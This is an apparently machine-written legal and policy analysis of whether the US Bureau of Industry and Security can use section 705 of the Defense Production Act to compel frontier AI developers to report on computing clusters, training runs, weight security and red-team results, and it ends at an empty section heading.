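# What a US agency may require AI developers to disclose under the Defense Production Act

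## The Defense Production Act and its use on AI developers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The government can use it to require manufacturers to fill government orders first, pay companies to build new capacity, and make companies answer questions about their business. So far, the government has mainly used the last of these powers on AI developers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as building the most capable AI models. That September it proposed replacing the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. BIS never finished the rule, but the statute still contains the power behind it, and this or a later administration could use it again.

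### What the Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The law originally had seven titles, or main parts. Three remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

Title I covers priorities and allocations. It lets the government require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of other work when the president deems that necessary or appropriate for national defense. Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the DPA to keep electricity and gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis, and that the government used it after Hurricane Maria in 2017 to prioritize contracts for food, bottled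 water and temporary housing.

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of something the national defense needs. The Defense Department administers most of this assistance. In April 2026, President Trump formally determined that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defense and invoked Title III to increase supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

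Title VII, "General Provisions", contains the power to obtain information from businesses, in section 705. It also contains the Act's definitions, its expiry date, a power to block certain corporate transactions, and a procedure for competing firms to make voluntary agreements to help with national defense. Trump invoked that procedure in June 2026 to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

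BIS uses section 705 to run industrial base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires meant to establish whether an industry can support the national defense. Other agencies, often the Defense Department and the armed services, request them. Most of the surveys cover routine topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending, with a few unusual questions tailored to the industry.

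Requiring a company to answer questions is a much smaller intrusion than ordering it to produce something. A Title I order changes what a company makes, for whom and when. An AI developer that receives a section 705 demand must answer the agency's questions, but it can go on training and selling its models as before. The demand cannot by itself make the developer delay a release or remove a safeguard. Answering does take staff time, and it gives the government some of the company's most sensitive information. The answers can also inform later action, since BIS wanted them partly to decide whether the government should stimulate or support the development of particular models.

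In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use, and defense officials warned that they might invoke the DPA if it refused. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the law to compel a company to make a product the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Lawyers expected that Anthropic could object that it did not already make the product the government wanted, or that the terms were unreasonable. Those objections to a production order are of little use to a company that has received a questionnaire, which would have to argue about the purpose and scope of the questions instead.

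Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has reauthorized its provisions at least 53 times since 1950 and has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that stay in force regardless of the expiry date. Section 705 is not one of them, so an agency could not use it to issue a new survey during a lapse.

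As of August 2026, the Act's information power was due to expire on September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap act from that month, would move the date to December 11. The president signed the stopgap act on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If the enacted text kept the draft's clause, the power will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts again. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 to report a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

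### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now.

A developer makes such a model through training runs. BIS defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition covers both the initial training on huge amounts of text and the later fine-tuning that shapes how the model responds. Training produces model weights, the numerical parameters of the model's neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why questions about who has them and how a company protects them come up so often.

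Frontier training needs a computing cluster, which is a large group of machines joined by fast networking so that they can work together on one job. BIS was interested only in clusters above a set size.

Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, often by people acting as attackers. A red team might check whether a model would help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

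President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model", and BIS adopted it. Such a model must be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels for each example), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition's examples are making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more accessible to non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

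A model that has the underlying ability to help with a weapon meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards that make it refuse. The definition is also broader than the term "dual-use" suggests, because it does not require the developer to sell to the military or intend any military use.

### From the 2023 order to an unfinished rule

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the DPA to collect information, on an ongoing basis, from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. Companies and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster were to report its location and total computing power.

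BIS issued its survey on January 26, 2024, close to the order's 90-day target. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the developers had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so results from different companies might not have been comparable. In the same article, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before they reached the public. Public safety is a natural reason to ask for test results, but the DPA is a statute about national defense, and much of the later argument stems from that difference.

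The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposed rule on September 9, 2024 and published it two days later. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January survey as a pilot. The full text, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), gave a much fuller defense rationale than Buchanan had. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them and how reliable and secure they were.

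Under the proposal, a company that planned or carried out a training run above a set size, or acquired a cluster above a set size, would notify BIS each quarter. BIS would then send it questions on four topics, ranging from development plans to a catch-all about safety and national security risks, and the company would have to answer. Companies that had completed the January survey would report only additions and changes. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

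The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment. In January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110.

The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the information, but it did not amend the DPA or automatically cancel the proposal. BIS had cited Biden's order, the DPA itself, and a 2012 order delegating DPA powers as authority for the proposal, and the last two remained in effect.

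BIS never finalized the proposal and appears never to have formally withdrawn it. The Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, its periodic list of rules in progress, still placed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage" months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

That listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finalize the rule. The same part of the agenda contained a rule on how to terminate certain trade investigations and a change to an export license exception, and Commerce later withdrew both, according to a summary of a subsequent agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The AI reporting rule is not on the firm's lists of pending, completed and withdrawn rules, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the absence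 is little evidence of the rule's status. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, classes the rule as proposed and not finalized, though the copy behind that entry dates from November 2024. Commerce most likely let the proposal go dormant.

Either way, a proposed rule is not binding, so no company has owed BIS a quarterly notice under it. The January 2024 survey is the working precedent, and the proposed rule is the best public evidence of what BIS thought it could ask for.

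In 2026 the federal government gets information from AI developers mainly through voluntary arrangements. A compulsory survey would matter most when a company declines to take part or withholds information the government thinks it needs.

### Three disputes

Objections to the survey and the proposed rule often run together three disputes that have different stakes.

The dispute about authority is whether section 705 applies to AI developers at all. Most of their customers are ordinary businesses and consumers, while the DPA concerns the industrial base for national defense. If a developer fully established that section 705 does not apply to it, it would not have to answer any of the questions.

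Even if the agency may question AI developers, a company can dispute which topics it may ask about. The company might accept that Commerce can ask how many large clusters exist and who owns them, but deny that it can demand safety test results or an account of any "risk" that someone in government considers a national security concern. Winning this argument would remove the disputed question but leave the rest of the survey in place.

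Even when an agency may ask about a topic, a company can dispute how much detail the agency requests and how often. For example, an agency that may ask how a company protects its model weights could request a one-page description or every internal security document, and it could ask once or every quarter. A company making this objection wants a narrower request or a longer deadline, and it doesn't have to challenge the agency's power to get one.

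## Checking that the agency holds the power

Before looking at individual questions, a developer that receives a demand under the DPA can check whether Section 705 permits this kind of demand, whether the agency holds the president's power to make it, whether that power is still in force, and whether the form has the clearance that federal law requires for government paperwork. A lack of authority would defeat the whole demand, but if only the clearance is missing, the agency can get it and send the form again.

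### What section 705 permits

Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Subsection (a) entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation sets a general rule for everyone who fits its description. A subpoena orders a particular person to testify or produce documents, and a federal district court can enforce it. "Otherwise" is broad enough to cover an ordinary questionnaire. On this wording, BIS did not need a new regulation to survey AI developers in January 2024 and would not need one to survey them again.

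Whichever route it takes, the government may obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. For an AI developer, that could mean a question about how many large clusters it owns, a periodic report on its training runs, an order to keep logs of who copies its model weights, a visit to a data center, or an interview under oath with its head of security. The 2024 proposal used only notices and written answers. The power comes with some procedural protections. A company can leave its original documents where it normally keeps them if it supplies certified copies or agrees with the government on their contents, and anyone under subpoena may have a lawyer and make a record of their own testimony.

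The power extends to "any person", so the recipient does not have to be a defense contractor. But the information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. The word "or" lets the agency argue that an answer is appropriate without showing that it is necessary, and the reference to discretion gives judges a reason to defer. A general government interest in AI is still not enough. An official deciding whether to subsidize new computing capacity for the military is administering the Act, but one who wants to know whether a chatbot is suitable for children is not obviously doing so.

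In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power "includes" obtaining information for industry studies, which assess the industrial base's capabilities to support the national defense. This sentence is the most natural legal basis for an AI survey, because an agency can study an industry without considering any particular order or subsidy. In 2024 BIS quoted both the general language and the 2003 addition.

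The word "includes" suggests that Congress was confirming one use of the power without limiting the power to that use. Still, an agency that relies on the 2003 sentence has to describe its work as a study of capabilities, such as what an industry can make, how much and how reliably. Questions about computing clusters and planned training runs easily fit that description. Questions about the harm a model could do need a further argument connecting them to national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as military production.

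### The scope-and-purpose condition

Section 705(a) also sets the limit most useful to a company objecting to a broad demand. The president must issue regulations ensuring that agencies use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry, and only if "no adequate and authoritative data" are available from a federal "or other responsible agency".

An agency has to define the purpose and scope of its inquiry before it uses the power, so it should not send an open-ended question and then work out from the answers what it was investigating. If it cites only "national security", it might have stated a purpose, but it has not said which facts it is looking for.

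The data requirement is meant to prevent duplicate requests. Before BIS asks a developer for its red-team results, it should check whether another agency already has them. This matters more in 2026 than it did in 2024, because voluntary arrangements now supply much of the government's information about frontier models. "Other responsible agency" is probably broad enough to include a state regulator. However, the requirement concerns data available from agencies, so a developer that has published its test results on its website would have to make the weaker argument that asking for them again is unnecessary. BIS could also fairly decide that a summary volunteered to another office is neither adequate nor authoritative.

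This condition is the best basis in the text for insisting on a targeted request, one limited to named facts, each tied to a stated defense purpose and no more burdensome than that purpose warrants. An agency that has defined its scope and purpose should be able to name the facts it wants and explain how each serves that purpose. The data requirement rules out questions that another agency can already answer. The limit on burden has less support, because section 705(a) contains no proportionality test and a company would have to argue that "necessary or appropriate" implies one.

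The scope is clear if BIS asks how many employees can copy the weights of a developer's largest model and whose approval they need, but a developer asked for any activity or risk that presents a national security concern has to work out the scope for itself. Under the 2024 proposed rule in the Federal Register, BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics. The rule set no outer limit, so BIS would have had to set one each time it wrote a questionnaire.

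A company's argument on this point has limits. The condition requires a defined scope but doesn't limit its size, so an agency could define an enormous inquiry in detail. Section 705(a) also doesn't require the agency to show the company its definition. The duty formally falls on the president, who must issue regulations, so a company in court would probably have to rely on those regulations as well as the statute.

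The wording looks deliberate, though. A separate provision in the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces, *Data collection authority of President*, grants a nearly identical power to collect data for administering certain defense chapters, with the same condition on scope, purpose and existing data.

### From the president to BIS

The DPA gives its powers to the president (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Presidents delegate them to agencies by executive order. For industrial base surveys, Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, which re-delegated it internally to BIS. A developer can ask BIS to identify both delegations.

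Other agencies have also held parts of the president's power. The notes to section 705 in the U.S. Code list a 1974 delegation of energy functions to the Secretary of Energy, and 2020 delegations to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security for the response to COVID-19. A president could therefore issue an order giving a different agency the power to question AI developers. Without a delegation that covers the subject, that agency's demand could be challenged even if BIS could lawfully ask the same questions.

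Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to survey AI developers but not BIS's authority to do so. BIS's general clearance for industrial surveys cites section 705 and two older orders, 12656 and 13603, as the source of that authority. BIS can survey an industry at another agency's request, so it does not need a presidential order for each one.

The revocation does create more work for anyone who wants to revive the 2024 proposal. BIS took its definition of a dual-use foundation model and its list of topics from the order, and it told commenters that the order dictated much of the information companies would have to report. A new survey would need its own justification for those choices. I think that would be a legal improvement, because section 705 requires a defined purpose, and carrying out a presidential instruction is a poor one.

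Commerce's rules for these surveys are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections". Section 702.3 provides for confidential treatment of companies' submissions. The 2024 proposal would have added a section 702.7, with special requirements for AI developers and owners of large clusters. Because BIS never finalized it, an AI developer that receives a survey today answers under the same general rules as any other company.

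### Whether the power is in force

Section 705 expires with most of the DPA under the sunset clause, which the U.S. Code titles *Termination of chapter*. A 2018 law set the expiry date at September 30, 2025. The provisions lapsed that autumn, and a November law then moved the date to January 30, 2026. A later extension moved it to September 30, 2026.

The stopgap law signed on September 2, H.R. 6500, extended the Act. The Congressional Record (2026) for September 1 contains the text the House took up that day, in which section 2004 replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the sunset clause, as the Senate draft had proposed. The Act did not lapse a second time that autumn, and as of December 5, 2026, the power is in force with six days left.

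Congress has not yet passed another extension. On November 30, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had no clear way forward on funding. Three days later, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a bill that would combine another stopgap with other priorities, possibly including the annual defense authorization bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune said the text might come out over the weekend.

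A funding stopgap would probably be short. The White House has requested one through March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and Representative Joe Courtney also expects an extension into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The stopgap would renew the DPA only if it included a separate clause extending the Act, as the September law did.

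The defense authorization bill could renew the DPA for a longer period. The House version, which passed 216–212, would extend it through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Congress has renewed the Act many times, so another extension seems likely, but the Act lapsed in 2025, so the extension may not arrive on time.

Section 705(a) grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapses, those words, read alone, would let BIS keep sending surveys until December 2028. But the sunset clause terminates section 705 along with most of the Act.

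The sunset clause probably prevails, at least for new surveys. In 2003 Congress added a section to the list of exceptions and, in the same law, added the industry-studies sentence to section 705, but it did not exempt section 705. The two-year period would still have some effect if it were read as letting the government gather evidence about violations that occurred before the Act expired. An agency could argue for broader authority, since some sections of the Act never expire and "this chapter" is arguably still in effect. A developer that received a new survey during a lapse would have a good objection, though it might not succeed.

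A lapse would not excuse a company that had already failed to answer on time, because Section 706 preserves suits and prosecutions over liabilities and offenses that arose before the termination date. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* cites a different clause, which protects the carrying out of contracts and other obligations "entered into" under the Act before it lapsed. That clause fits a government supply contract better than a questionnaire, which a company does not enter into. The hardest case would be a survey that arrived before the lapse but was due during it, because the company would not yet have missed the deadline when the Act expired.

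### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA through September 2031, would leave the basic information power in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would raise the maximum fines for refusing to comply and for wrongly disclosing confidential answers, each from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personally identifiable information, which it defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.

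Under that bar, BIS could still ask how many people have access to a developer's model weights and how the company screens those people, but it would have more trouble demanding the employees' background checks or user conversations that reveal private details. The Congressional Research Service describes no change to the scope-and-purpose condition, so the argument for targeted requests would still apply.

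The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee that coordinates DPA use across the government. This would give officials another place to develop a defense rationale for studying AI companies, but the subcommittee would do analysis, and the summary does not describe any new power for it to question companies.

The renewal in the House defense authorization bill probably contains similar changes. A June draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026), written to attach a DPA renewal to that bill, shares wording with H.R. 7688 on Title I. The final text could still differ, and a stopgap law that only changed the expiration date would leave section 705 as it is.

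### Clearance for the form

Where the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 applies, a developer does not have to answer a federal information request, and cannot face a penalty for ignoring it, unless the request displays a currently valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A developer should therefore check that the number is there and has not expired.

For the 2024 proposal, BIS planned to use an existing OMB control number, 0694-0119, which covers many different surveys under a general clearance for its assessments of US industries and critical technologies. BIS estimated that the AI reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies had to report, the top of BIS's range, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of work for one full-time employee. BIS considered the 5,000-hour total small enough to leave the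 burden estimate for the general clearance unchanged.

Whether the general clearance suited an AI survey is debatable. Most BIS surveys mainly collect routine business data, while an AI survey might consist largely of questions about red-team results and the security of model weights. A company could argue that OMB had not really reviewed this kind of collection. BIS could reply that the clearance covers critical technologies and allows industry-specific questions. Even if the company won, BIS could seek a separate clearance. A valid OMB control number does not establish that section 705 permits the questions.

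### A survey or a standing duty

The proposal would also have required companies to act first. In an ordinary survey, BIS chooses the recipients and sends them a questionnaire, and a company that has answered completely is finished unless BIS sends another request. Under proposed section 702.7, a company would have had to monitor its own plans and notify BIS without being asked. It would then have had to keep filing for seven quarters after its last notification, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

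Section 705 gives reasonable support for a recurring duty. It lets the president act by regulation, and it covers "reports" and the keeping of records, both of which can continue over time. BIS argued that AI was changing fast enough to require an ongoing assessment. The objection that a "study" normally has an end is not very strong, because the 2003 sentence only illustrates a broader power.

The scope-and-purpose condition is harder to satisfy with a standing duty to report. BIS would need either to define the inquiry clearly enough in the rule to cover every later questionnaire, or to define it again each time. BIS would also hold more data after each round, which weakens the case for asking the same question again. The proposal partly addressed this by allowing companies to report only what had changed since the January survey.

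A one-time survey avoids most of these problems, and BIS can send one without first writing a new rule. Its main weakness is that BIS has to know whom to ask. If BIS had never heard of a company that bought a large cluster, the company would not receive a questionnaire, whereas a standing rule would require it to report without being asked.

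## Showing that the questions serve national defense

An agency with section 705 authority must still show that its questions serve national defense. This is harder to show for a question about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon than for one about who owns large computing clusters, and several critics think the Act does not authorize the first kind of question.

### What counts as national defense

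The Act defines "national defense" to cover much more than the armed forces. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term means programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

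Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States and make the country less vulnerable to them. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", that are so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. A power grid clearly qualifies. A frontier model is a harder case, but a model that could break into the grid's control systems is relevant to protecting the grid.

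Congress expanded this definition over decades. The 1950 version covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to Mehra (2025) in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Congress added space in 1970, energy production more generally in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That may be a fair criticism of the policy, but Congress put these additions into the statute, so a court could not simply return to the 1950 meaning.

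In its 2024 proposal, BIS quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of "national defense", omitting the reference to critical infrastructure protection. That reference is probably the best textual support for asking about a model's hacking abilities, and a future survey could cite it.

BIS also relied on a congressional finding in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy* that the overall competitiveness of the US economy "deeply and directly" influences the industrial capacity the government uses for defense. Congress found the same of US industries' ability to make internationally competitive products profitably while keeping up their research. This helps explain why an AI developer with mostly civilian customers might matter to defense. However, the finding grants no power, and its logic would apply to almost any industry. Companies that object to a heavy reporting burden can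 also use it, since slowing developers down would hurt their competitiveness.

Two other statements in the declaration seem more useful to an agency. Congress wanted agencies responsible for defense acquisition to "continuously assess" the domestic industrial base, and Executive Order 13603 calls for assessment "on an ongoing basis". Both support repeated surveys, although Congress was mainly concerned with suppliers, materials and skilled labor. The declaration also directs agencies to use the Act's authorities to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks, which supports questions about weapons better than anything Congress wrote about competitiveness.

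A developer does not have to be a defense contractor already. The Act defines the domestic industrial base as sources that provide, or "would be reasonably expected to provide", materials or services for national defense, in peacetime as well as in war. A company with no military business could object that the Act defines a "domestic source" by its work under a federal contract. But a company that is only expected to become a supplier would not have such a contract yet, and section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base" rather than the defined term "domestic industrial base". I don't think the lack of a contract would be a strong objection for a leading developer.

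### BIS's four justifications

In its proposed rule in the Federal Register, BIS gave four reasons the government needed information about dual-use foundation models: to help ensure that the models were available to defense suppliers, that they were safe and reliable, and that they could resist cyberattack, and to prepare for their hostile use.

BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products work in more environments and respond better to unexpected signals. It said other countries were building these models into their own defenses, so US suppliers would need to do the same, and the government had to be ready to ensure that the models were available to them. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and what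 the models were like. The answers would help it decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model.

This argument fits the Act well, because Title III lets the government pay for capacity that defense needs. In 2024, though, it depended on a prediction. BIS's examples included AI-piloted flight and intelligent sensors, which are not obviously uses of general-purpose models, and BIS claimed only that foundation models "could" improve such products. Mehra also objects that AI is not in short supply. That is a reasonable argument against a subsidy but a weaker one against a survey, since the government may need the survey to find out whether there is a shortage. A model can also be widely available to businesses but unavailable to the military on terms the military accepts.

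The reliability argument is that a model inside a military product could behave unpredictably and cause an accident. BIS wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them, so that the government could judge where defense suppliers could use them. But a developer's tests of a general model may reveal little about how it would perform inside a finished product such as a missile defense system, and the Defense Department can test what it buys or require testing in the contract. BIS can answer that the government needs to compare models before it chooses one, and that a flaw in a widely used model could affect many suppliers at once.

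BIS argued that a hostile actor might use a cyberattack to disable or manipulate a model on which the military relied, and that the government therefore needed to know about developers' security measures, resources and practices. This argument works well for tampering, since an attacker who altered a model during training could affect every product built on it. It is weaker for theft, because copying the weights does not necessarily make the original model less reliable. The government would have to justify questions about weight theft mostly by what an adversary could do with the copy.

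The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use a model to develop weapons, so it wanted to know about any dangerous capabilities that developers had found. It listed red-team tests of whether a model could lower the barriers to biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

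The argument from hostile use applies even if no defense supplier uses the model, which makes it the broadest of BIS's reasons and the furthest from an ordinary study of industrial capacity. It still has a plausible link to the Act, because if a model makes it easier to produce a pathogen, for example, the government might use Title III to expand vaccine production. But BIS also wanted to ensure that developers had adequate safeguards, and section 705 gives it no power to order a developer to add them. An agency relying on hostile use should therefore say which investment or other action under the Act the answers would inform.

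### What earlier surveys asked

Agencies have mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments of particular industries, according to Bullock's 2024 analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. BIS assessed the AI industry in 1994. The usual aim is to draw attention to possible declines in domestic manufacturing, according to the Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*.

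Some surveys have also looked at security. In 2011 the Commerce Department asked telecommunications companies about the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks, and about security incidents such as the discovery of unauthorized equipment. Officials were worried about Chinese spying. In December 2023 Commerce announced a survey of how US companies obtained semiconductors, including older types of chips, partly to learn how dependent important supply chains were on China.

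Compared with these, much of what BIS asked AI developers looks familiar. A question about who owns large clusters is close to a normal question about production capacity, and a question about protecting model weights resembles the telecommunications survey's questions about security. The question about red-team results does seem to be a new kind. The telecommunications survey concerned threats to networks that the country relied on, whereas a biological weapons test concerns the harm that a working product could do to other people.

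The 2024 proposal's standing duty was also unusual, since past assessments produced a picture of an industry at one time.

Even ordinary surveys have drawn objections. According to Bullock, President George H. W. Bush said after signing a 1992 renewal of the Act that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. The 2003 sentence on industry studies seems to have settled that objection, since Congress did not limit the studies to wartime.

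Companies appear to have rarely fought over the Act's limits in court. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025), written by a Pentagon industrial base official, quotes a description of case law on the Act as "near non-existent". Ward attributes this partly to the government rarely using the Act disruptively enough to make companies sue. BIS has a long record of surveys, but there are hardly any rulings on how far they can go.

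### The case that the Act does not reach safety information

Early critics of Executive Order 14110 focused on the lack of an emergency. At a 2024 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what AI test results had to do with defense production, and called the order's use of the Act illegal and an executive overreach. The member said that the country was not at war and that AI was not a temporary emergency, and cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general told the Commerce Secretary that the reporting requirements lacked legal authority. In testimony to a House committee, Chilson (2024) also called the order a misuse of the Act, but accepted that the president could direct how the government itself used AI.

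The emergency argument is not a very convincing reading of section 705, which does not require a war or a declared emergency. The Act's definition of the industrial base also expressly covers peacetime. The question about defense production is better because it concerns what the government would do with developers' answers.

Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but points out that the information an agency requests must still serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. Mehra reads the Act as ensuring that critical goods and services are available for national defense, and argues that disclosure of training methods and model vulnerabilities instead produces "abstract knowledge" that would mostly help the government design future AI regulation.

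Mehra supports this with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about an order President Clinton issued under a law on government procurement. That law let the president do what he considered necessary to carry it out, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. still required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes. Mehra would require an AI order under the DPA to show the same kind of connection, address specific threats, and tie each measure to a tangible defense need.

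I think Mehra is right that the questions must be connected to national defense, but less persuasive about whether they are. Much of the criticism concerns the order's statements about ethics, labeling, discrimination and jobs, which come from its general introduction and principles and are not among BIS's four defense justifications. The brief came out four months after BIS published those justifications but does not examine them in detail. Its history of the Act is mostly about production orders and financial support, and is less informative about when the government can conduct a study.

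Mehra would also accept some compulsory disclosure, and predicts that courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra also suggests that the president could require developers to evaluate and train models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks, which would demand much more of them than reporting existing test results. The disagreement with BIS is therefore partly about how the government explains its questions.

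Another objection was that the threats were too speculative. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* doubted whether advanced models could cause the harms the government cited, noting that a $5 million prize was still on offer for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. That comparison is now out of date, since models reached gold-medal level in 2025. The article also complained that industry had not agreed on what "safe, reliable, and effective" AI means. That complaint is still relevant, because an agency would need to define those words before asking about them.

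A more recent argument is based on section 705's place in the Act. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), which considers whether the government could require developers to submit models for vetting before release, describes Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that mainly help administer the rest of the Act. It treats the title's power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies. On this view, an agency should not base its governance of frontier AI on a supporting provision.

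This objection is strong against compulsory vetting, because section 705 contains no power to approve or reject a product, but it is weaker against a questionnaire. Ball and Frazier acknowledge that Commerce can use Title VII to assess the capabilities of the industrial base. A model that many defense suppliers share could be a weak point in their supply chains. Ball and Frazier's reading would still exclude questions that relate only to general consumer safety.

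### The case that it does

Bullock concludes that the legal case for the 2024 proposal was strong because section 705 is broad and expressly mentions industry studies. Nothing in the Act limits it as a whole to increasing defense production, and presidents of both parties have used its other powers for purposes well outside weapons manufacturing, such as blocking Chinese acquisitions of US semiconductor companies.

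Bullock also cites a 2021 paper by James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Baker expected that using section 705 to question AI companies would bring "challenge and controversy", but he thought the section was clearly written and the authority was strong.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, adds that the Biden administration's reporting requirements make it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. I would give this precedent only modest weight. It shows how one administration read the law and that companies were willing to answer, but no court approved that reading, and the next administration revoked the order that imposed the requirements.

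Military use is more important evidence. In 2024 BIS had to argue that foundation models would probably become useful to defense suppliers. By February 2026 Anthropic had a Pentagon contract. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also agreed to terms for classified work. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", the policy behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company whose model the military already uses would have trouble arguing that it is outside the industrial base for national defense.

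The evidence on hostile use has also improved. Ball and Frazier report that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a task that would take people about 20 hours. An agency can now cite an existing model, rather than a hypothetical future one, to justify questions about hacking ability. It would need separate evidence to show that models are equally dangerous in biology or that self-replication is a defense problem.

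I think section 705 probably covers AI developers and at least some information about the safety of their models. The argument is strongest when the military uses the model or when a dangerous capability bears on a specific defense investment. It is much weaker if the agency asks for every safety record a company has because some of them might be useful.

### How a court might read the Act

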